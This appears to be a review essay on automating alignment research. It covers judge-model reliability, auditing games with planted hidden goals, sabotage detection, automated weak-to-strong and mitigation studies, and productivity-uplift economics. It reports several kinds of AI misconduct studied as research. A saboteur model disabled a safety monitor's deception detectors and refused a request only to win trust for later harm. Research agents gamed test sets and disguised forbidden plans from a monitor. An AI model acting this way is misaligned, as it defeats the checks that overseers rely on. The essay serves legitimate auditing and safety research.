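Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. The next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. Both had an advantage because the team had refined the judging prompts around mistakes these models made. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with about three transcripts for each, which is too few to show reliably how well Opus judges any particular behaviour.

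*AURA-Eval* (2026), a separate framework for testing whether agents act safely, measures how often AI judges agree with people and how often people agree with one another. Overall, the verdict of five AI judges matched the human label on 76.5% of 226 samples, and three human annotators agreed with one another 77.1% of the time. The gap was wider on the main question, whether the agent's action was safe. There, the judges matched people 78.6% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. The overall figures are close partly because people disagreed more on the other questions.

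When all five judges agreed, they matched the human label 97.7% of the time. A laboratory could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and have people label the rest, although the unanimous cases were probably the easy ones.

Raw agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested a detector for whether an agent had verified its work. Human reviewers answered "no" for 75 of 81 records, so a detector that always said "no" would have agreed with them 93% of the time while detecting nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

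kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The detector scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. People's answers scored no better when compared with one another, which suggests that the records often didn't contain enough information to settle the question. For most records in this study, reviewers could also see the automatic labels and approved them all in one step, which makes agreement more likely.

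*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) hid the AI judges' verdicts from its human reviewer, which is a better test, but the reviewer checked only ten transcripts for each of three judges. One judge agreed with the reviewer on 7 of 10. The paper attributes the disagreement to the reviewer misreading the grading instructions. That may be right, but human review doesn't test a judge's accuracy if researchers side with the judge whenever the two disagree.

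Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *Audit tools of the trade*, GLM-5.2's and Kimi K3's rankings of conversations had correlations of about 0.9 with each other, but only 0.60 to 0.73 with MiniMax M2.5's. Anthropic found that GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better marks than other judges did. Anthropic also says that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though comparisons between models are generally informative. The judges seem good enough to choose which transcripts a person should read first, which already saves a lot of time.

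Checking a judge against human labels can't reveal which scenarios an evaluation is missing. Gupta and colleagues used Opus 4.1 for every stage of their four evaluations. If Opus doesn't classify some subtle kind of flattery as flattery, it may neither write scenarios that provoke it nor mark it when it appears. People who label the resulting transcripts would agree with Opus and still miss the problem. Using different models for different stages should help, since they write different tests. When asked for political questions, for example, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats than any other model.

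### Auditing games

When an auditor finds no flaws in a model, the model may have none or the auditor may have missed them. Auditing games avoid this ambiguity by having one team train a model to have a hidden flaw, which investigators then try to find without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded its answers, and to keep this secret. Three of four human teams discovered the goal, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. Four months later, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for agents, including one that played the same game:

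| Agent | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, single run | Find the goal that the human teams looked for | 13% |
| Investigator, many runs pooled | The same | 42% |
| Evaluation writer | Build a test that separates models with a given flaw from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teamer | Find unnamed flaws by holding hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 flaws |

Four teams are a small sample, but the human teams were almost certainly better than a single agent. If each team had only a single agent's 13% chance of success, at least three of the four would succeed less than 1% of the time. The teams may not have been much better than the pooled agents, because with the pooled agents' 42% chance, at least three would succeed about 20% of the time. The pooled agents are also the fairer comparison, because a team combines several people's ideas.

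However, Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator. It tried to prevent overfitting, but acknowledges that the agent's results may be unrepresentative.

If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, and the right answer was obvious once found, four runs would be enough to reach 43%, roughly the pooled figure. If "many" means more than four, either the runs kept making the same mistakes or the system that combined them often failed to recognise the right answer. Anthropic introduced pooling after noticing that single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

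The other two agents also had limits. The evaluation writer failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teamer found its seven flaws in the sense that the many suspicious transcripts it produced included evidence of them. A person then had to review those transcripts.

### Whether better tools help

One game can't show which tools help an auditor in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or praising only Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. Their investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and could always chat with the target. They then gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model:

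| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many pieces of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model writes many prompts that make the target write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's own replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

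These rates are generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

In the three best tools, a helper model did work that the investigator could have done itself. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered the same techniques without a helper, success stayed at about 35%. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never tried it. Other tools distracted the investigator. For example, the honesty adjustment often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", because a tool can produce good evidence that the agent then ignores or misreads. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

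Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases. One group of targets was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 of 16, because it showed features related to regulation, which gave the investigator something to ask about. But two of the helper-model tools, which need no access to the model's internals, raised it to 15 of 16.

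How the target model acquired its flaw affected the audits' success more than most tools did. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from examples of it. With the best tool, audits succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing, success averaged 22%, and no tool added more than about 2 percentage points. Real flaws probably come more often from what a model does and gets rewarded for in training than from documents describing them, so results on the harder group may be a better guide to how well audits would find real flaws.

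AuditBench has no human comparison, so we don't know whether a human team would score 22% or 90% on the hardest models. People can't repeat the same audit once they have learned the answer, which is one reason for using agents to compare tools.

### A person working with an agent

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, come closest to measuring the combination that companies use. They trained three copies of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, and also included two harmless models. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs made the functions that detect deception return empty lists.

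Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit of five models, three of which were saboteurs. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left it out. The average scores didn't reveal it either, because even the harmless models often behaved erratically. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. If reading a transcript takes five minutes, reading all 2,100 would have taken 175 hours, but the agent's ranking made a two-hour audit possible. This was a large uplift, though not automation, because Bowman still had to read transcripts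 to find the sabotage.

However, this result comes from one game with one expert, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, which behaves much better than the harmless models in the game. The summarising step also looks easier to improve than the agent's ability to invent good tests.

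### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers can score auditors only on flaws they planted themselves, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. On the other hand, they trained their models hard not to confess, and many natural flaws, such as flattery, are easy to see.

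Agents have found natural flaws too. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several behaviours that the company later reported for Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model could drift into. But discoveries alone don't give a success rate for an agent or a human auditor, because nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

### Models that notice the test

Tests written by an AI agent may be recognizable as tests. Anthropic compared real chats with messages that Petri's auditor wrote while posing as a user, and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some of the auditor's scenarios were dated before the target model's training data ended, which could reveal to the model that the conversation wasn't live.

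Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible before the target sees it. Staff also revised the seed instructions by hand. For Claude models, the two changes together led to a median drop of 47% in how often targets said they were in a test. The filter alone cut the rate by 37%, and the revised instructions alone cut it by 22%. These figures count only suspicions that a model states, and Anthropic has no firm evidence about unstated ones.

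The changes that increased realism also often hid the opportunity for misbehaviour in ordinary material, and some models missed it. Those models then scored lower on measures of drastic action taken on their own initiative, although they had never faced the choice, and someone had to read the transcripts to discover this.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on evaluations, and combined it with Bloom. In the new version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, an agent turns a description of a behaviour into seed instructions and grading criteria, and Petri then runs the tests. An add-on called Dish puts the target inside the software it would use in real work. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the system prompt and tools then come from that software, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. That should remove some of the clues, though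 the auditor still designs the scenario and writes the conversation.

One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs shows why the remaining clues matter. An employee in the simulation demanded that the saboteur release another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur recalled its goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It then refused. A judge that saw only the refusal would have marked it as good behaviour.

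## AI agents that carry out alignment research projects

Agents that explain neurons or audit models do one kind of work within a larger project. Anthropic has also given agents whole alignment problems and let them propose methods, run experiments and decide what to try next. In two studies published in 2026, the agents scored higher than human researchers. But people chose both problems and how to score the answers, and much alignment research has no such score.

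### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose answers they aren't clever enough to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues, studies this problem with a small model standing in for the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak baseline.
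2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the result.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the large model recovers:

gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline)

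Suppose the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the large model reaches 70% after learning from the small model, it has recovered half the gap, for a score of (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the large model is no better than the small one. Here, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.05, so a lucky training run can be mistaken for progress.

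### The weak-to-strong experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared people and agents on this problem. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, and their best method recovered 97%. With the accuracies in the example above, the researchers' result would be 64.6% accuracy and the agents' would be 79.4%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

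People had chosen the problem, the two models, the datasets and the scoring measure. They gave the agents working code for the earlier methods and started each one in a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools. The agents did the rest of the work and shared their findings and code with one another. One of their methods, which scored 0.68, trained the large model first on the examples its teacher was most confident about and then on all of them. Another, which scored 0.78, estimated which of the teacher's labels were probably wrong and corrected them before training.

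The vague directions helped a lot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little less than three times as much as the humans. More detailed instructions did harm. In development runs, agents with a fixed workflow rushed into full experiments, while agents without one often ran a small test of an idea first.

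The agents had several advantages in the comparison. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers to the test set as often as they liked. Some retrained a model with many random seeds and kept the version that happened to score highest. Others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the agents' development process, so 0.97 is probably too high an estimate for new data.

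But the best method also worked on datasets the agents hadn't used to develop it, so luck doesn't explain the whole improvement. It recovered 94% of the gap on judging maths answers and 47% on judging code. The code result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The second method the researchers tried recovered 75% on maths but made the model worse at judging code.

The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method they tested the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78, and don't report a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The label-correcting method relies on the large model having fairly clear preferences before training, and the preferences that the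 researchers extracted were too weak. They suspect this was because they simply asked the model to choose between "A" and "B".

### Fixing ten known alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical job of training misbehaviour out of small models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The ten target failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). The version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the agents worked only on failures that researchers had already described and knew how to measure.

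For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours developing methods. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a monitor checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents couldn't train the target to imitate a stronger model.

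The score resembles the one in the weak-to-strong experiment. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They then took the geometric mean, which heavily penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets 0.43, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.63. A method gets zero if it fails to improve one of the benchmarks or clearly damages the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

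According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in Petri's simulated conversations. These results are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. But the gains didn't carry over when the agents had only one benchmark to work with, so much of the credit belongs to the people who chose several different ones.

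### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study's team then implemented and scored. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

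Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers never saw a result and so couldn't revise their ideas, while an agent could try again half an hour after a mistake. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. A researcher who learned that her method had made the model worse at maths might have fixed it by training more gently.

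The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts at each failure, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top method would appear about 8 points better than it was. Luck would inflate the best of four or five human ideas much less.

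Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% averages the human ideas, while the 85% averages the best results from several agent runs. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human idea. That would mean the best human idea closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap, even though it was a first attempt with no feedback.

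The cost difference is harder to dismiss. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 at the study's price of $4 an hour for model use, not counting the graphics processors. One researcher working the full eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. A laboratory with good benchmarks could therefore afford to run agents on every failure it can measure, even if a human team with the same feedback would do as well.

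Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting directions had helped a lot in the April experiment, but those directions were vague and mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing. In August, the agents had the literature survey, which contained plenty of human ideas. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.

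### Cheating, and a harder test

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the study reported. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents didn't consider cheating. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future model might.

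The study also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, which is closer to what a laboratory would eventually want. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of Sonnet's more than 50 solutions used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

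The two figures are close, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly, and only for these ten failures. Anthropic's training also has to address problems the study didn't measure, such as political bias. The early version had already received some alignment training. The result shows that an agent can quickly improve a stronger model's score on known problems, but not that it could replace the rest of the training.

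Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, but no outside team appears to have published a replication. Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. Groups outside Anthropic have started running similar agents on other alignment tasks, but without a human comparison that would show whether the agents do better than people. In the closest outside test of a whole project, by Kirgis and colleagues, agents wrote papers on questions that had no fixed score to improve, and experts rejected the papers.

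### Why alignment research might be harder to automate

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could convince a laboratory that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing the research are honest. They start from the premise that alignment research must eventually provide a reliable estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A team making models more capable can train a model and run a benchmark to see whether it improved, but an alignment team can't safely test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. It has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about how the dangerous model would act if it had that chance.

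Human researchers also misjudge such evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under study recognize that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these, but in alignment a laboratory could deploy the model before that happens.

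Ten sound papers can add up to a false conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%. Agents that share training may make the same assumptions, so a laboratory that runs more of them could get very little extra evidence from many more papers.

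The weak-to-strong experiment included a small example of a wrong result that looked right. On the maths dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had built a second test from different problems to check whether methods worked more widely, but those that used such shortcuts passed it too. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts. If they had looked only at the two scores, they might have concluded that the agents had found a better way to supervise strong models.

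### The case that much of it is ordinary engineering

However, much of what alignment researchers do is ordinary machine-learning engineering. They build datasets, train models and check whether some unwanted behaviour became rarer. In the August study, the agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents have become good at this kind of work in capabilities research, and scoring the results on honesty instead of speed doesn't make it harder.

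*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* argues, much as Carlsmith does, that AI can automate empirical research more easily than conceptual research. Its author's work is more conceptual than most safety research, so the author expects the field's average speed-up to be larger than their own. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, however, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research gets clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thinking, and its author stresses how uncertain it is.

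Both sides accept that agents can help with measurable work. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why they chose problems with benchmarks, which they consider comparatively safe to automate. The two sides disagree about how much of the danger from future AI such work can remove, since failures that nobody has noticed yet have no benchmark for agents to improve on.

Some failures are also slow to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only after a model has been working on a task for days. If each of the 150 attempts at a fix took two days to test instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need 60 days to test them all. Alignment research would then progress more slowly than capabilities research with faster feedback, even if both were engineering problems and used equally skilled agents.

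Anthropic suggests that agents might eventually help with the unmeasurable part too. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, researchers could use it to train AI systems to judge vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. Bowkis and colleagues point out that to know whether a system trained on easy cases also judges hard ones correctly, we need a way to check its answers on the hard ones, which we lacked in the first place. They see some hope in predicting how training generalises, or in breaking hard judgements into easier ones, but consider both unsolved.

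### Measuring the two kinds of uplift separately

No published measurement appears to compare uplift for alignment teams with uplift for capabilities teams. The two Anthropic studies tested agents working largely on their own and didn't measure how much AI speeds up human alignment researchers.

A company could start by splitting its staff survey by type of work, but the survey would need to count the time people spend checking results. Suppose a capabilities researcher and an alignment researcher each have a project that takes 40 hours without AI, 20 of them coding. Agents cut the coding to 4 hours for both, but each now has to check work that she didn't write:

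| | Capabilities project | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with AI | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Extra checking | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Everything else | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | 25 hours | 34 hours |
| Speed uplift | 1.6× | 1.18× |

If the survey asked only about coding, both teams would say that AI had made them five times as fast. The company would also need to record how much computing power each team had and decide where to count work that serves both purposes, such as making a model follow instructions better.

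A randomized trial would be more convincing. METR's pilot compared people using a newer model with people using an older one on a fixed research task. A trial with the same design could include one alignment task and one capabilities task of similar length. Each participant would do both, so that differences between alignment and capabilities researchers didn't affect the result. The alignment task would need a known answer that neither the participant nor the model had seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ended, and a model with a deliberately planted flaw would also work. Evaluators should score correctness as well as speed, since otherwise an agent that helped someone reach a wrong answer in half the time would count as a twofold uplift.

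## From faster tasks to faster research

In the last example, agents made the capabilities researcher's coding four times as fast, even counting the extra checking. But coding was half of her project, so she finished the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Her laboratory may gain even less, because its research also depends on computing power.

### Amdahl's law

To derive the general rule, treat the time that the old work took as 1. If AI speeds up a share *f* of that work by *s* times, this part now takes *f* / *s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

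speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

With *f* at one half and *s* at 4, that is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6.

The formula is also a useful check on large claims. For a week of pre-AI work to go four times as fast, AI has to speed up more than three-quarters of it, because the remaining quarter alone would take all the available time. If AI makes the affected tasks ten times as fast, those tasks must have filled 83% of the original week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves less than seven hours for work that AI doesn't speed up, including meetings, planning and working through results.

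### Half of which week?

Now suppose a survey respondent says she spends half her time on tasks that AI makes four times as fast. If she means her time before AI, she is 1.6 times as fast overall, as above. But she may well mean her time now. In that case, the four hours she spends on those tasks in an eight-hour day replace 16 hours of unaided work. Adding her other four hours, she does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so she is 2.5 times as fast.

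Amdahl's law gives the same result if *f* is the share of time the faster tasks would have taken without AI. That share is 16 of the 20 hours, or 0.8, and the formula gives 2.5. The two answers differ only because one weights the tasks by the time they took before AI and the other by the time they take now.

Surveys often leave this open. METR points out that people could answer even its own speed question for either the tasks they would have done without AI or the tasks they do now. It guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may have considered the tasks they do now, which would inflate their answers.

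Neither 1.6 nor 2.5 is necessarily the gain in value. That also depends on how well extra output from the faster tasks can make up for less of everything else. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for someone who divides her time as well as possible:

value gain = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between the faster tasks and the rest. At 0, the person needs both in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At 1, she keeps dividing her time as she did before, and the gain is *s* to the power *f*. For a fourfold speed-up, the formula gives these results:

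| Elasticity (ε) | Gain if the tasks took half her time before AI | Gain if they take half her time now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.25× |
| 1 | 2× | 2× |
| 2 | 2.5× | 1.6× |

The two columns run in opposite directions. If the faster tasks are a good substitute for the rest, people move a lot of time into them. Someone with an elasticity of 2 who now spends half her time on the faster tasks would have spent only a fifth on them before AI, so the speedup helped her less than we would infer from her current share. If we surveyed people about their shares both before AI and now, we could calculate the elasticity and then the gain.

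Using the old week's shares isn't enough if the speed-up is measured on new tasks. METR makes this criticism of Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took the share of work in which people regularly use Claude, 11%, from the mix of jobs before AI, but they took the fivefold speed-up from the requests people sent to Claude. A translator might send Claude only the paragraphs it handles well, so the speed-up on those is weak evidence about the rest of her translating.

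### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

Task substitution is the main reason speedups overstate gains in value. Cunningham gives a hypothetical example in which he spends five minutes a day getting ChatGPT to do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, so he seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But his formula puts the gain in value at only about 5% if he also spent about five minutes a day on literature reviews before, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

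The value of the extra work explains where the missing hours go. Suppose a dashboard takes the researcher ten hours by hand and one hour with AI. She can think of three that might help, and she would give up six, three and two hours of her other work, respectively, to get them. Without AI she makes none, because each would take more time than it is worth. With AI she makes all three, spending three hours on work worth 11 hours to her, so she gains eight. Measured by speed, she saves 27 hours, because the dashboards would have taken 30 hours by hand and took her three.

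If each dashboard had taken 100 hours by hand, she would still gain eight, but the speed measure would show a gain of 297. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that, in general, speed on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. They suggest this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity statistics show only modest growth.

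The evidence that people do a lot of such work comes from small samples. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made up 27% of what they did with Claude in 2025. One METR staff member estimated that it made up about 47% of their sample, measured by the time the work would have taken by hand. Some developers in the late-2025 trial also told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents, choosing ones that suited the AI.

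These shares are large enough to change the estimated gain. In the example with 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, 16 of the hours were AI-assisted. If 27% of those hours were worth nothing, the gain would fall from 2.5 to about 2, and if 47% were, to about 1.6. Since some of the extra work is useful, the true figure should lie between these estimates and 2.5.

Cunningham suggests two ways to measure substitution directly. Researchers could list their possible tasks and mark which ones they would do with AI and without it. Or an experimenter could add a short chore to each task, such as a minute of solving CAPTCHAs, and see which tasks people stop doing. They would presumably drop the least valuable ones first.

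### Adding computing power

A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, which it needs to run both experiments and agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

Economists usually model two inputs like these with the same type of formula that Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. Giving labour and computing power equal weight, it is:

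research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Labour here means effective labour, so four times as much could mean four times as many researchers, or the same researchers with AI making them four times as productive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, perhaps through smaller and better-chosen experiments. Below 1, they are complements, and output has a ceiling no matter how much labour the laboratory adds. At exactly 1, output is the square root of compute times labour.

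Here is what happens to output when computing power stays fixed at 1:

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 4 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy substitution) | 2.3× | 330× | None |
| 1 | 2× | 32× | None |
| 0.83 | 1.9× | 10× | About 30× |
| 0.7 | 1.8× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Whether the elasticity is 0.7 or 2.58 matters little for a fourfold gain in labour, but much more for a thousandfold gain, which a laboratory might get by fully automating its research. A compute bottleneck could therefore barely show up in today's uplift figures and still stop an intelligence explosion later. The exception is an elasticity close to zero, at which even today's uplift would barely speed up research.

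### Estimates of how well labour replaces compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate this elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. They estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher.

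Their first model counts all research computing power alike and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. Their second model assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and compute can't substitute for each other at all.

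The models give different results because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on machines rather than people. If we count raw computing power, that share grew as the input became cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that the companies were substituting machines for people. But if we count near-frontier experiments, the input became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that the companies couldn't easily use people instead.

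Neither estimate is very secure. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, the first fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. The second has a more basic problem because they had no yearly data on research computing power. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumed third is also doubtful, because a later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to final training runs.

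More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and propose that companies run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and reports that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. But Tadepalli borrows these values from models of the wider economy, and they describe how well one research task can replace another, or how well AI labour can replace human labour. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, so he assumes that this disputed bottleneck doesn't limit progress when he finds that AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49%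 of his simulations.

### Would compute stop the acceleration?

The argument for a severe bottleneck is that machine learning is an experimental science. Researchers can't work out in advance which ideas will succeed, and as the easy ideas run out, they need more experiments to find the next one that works. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about five times as fast.

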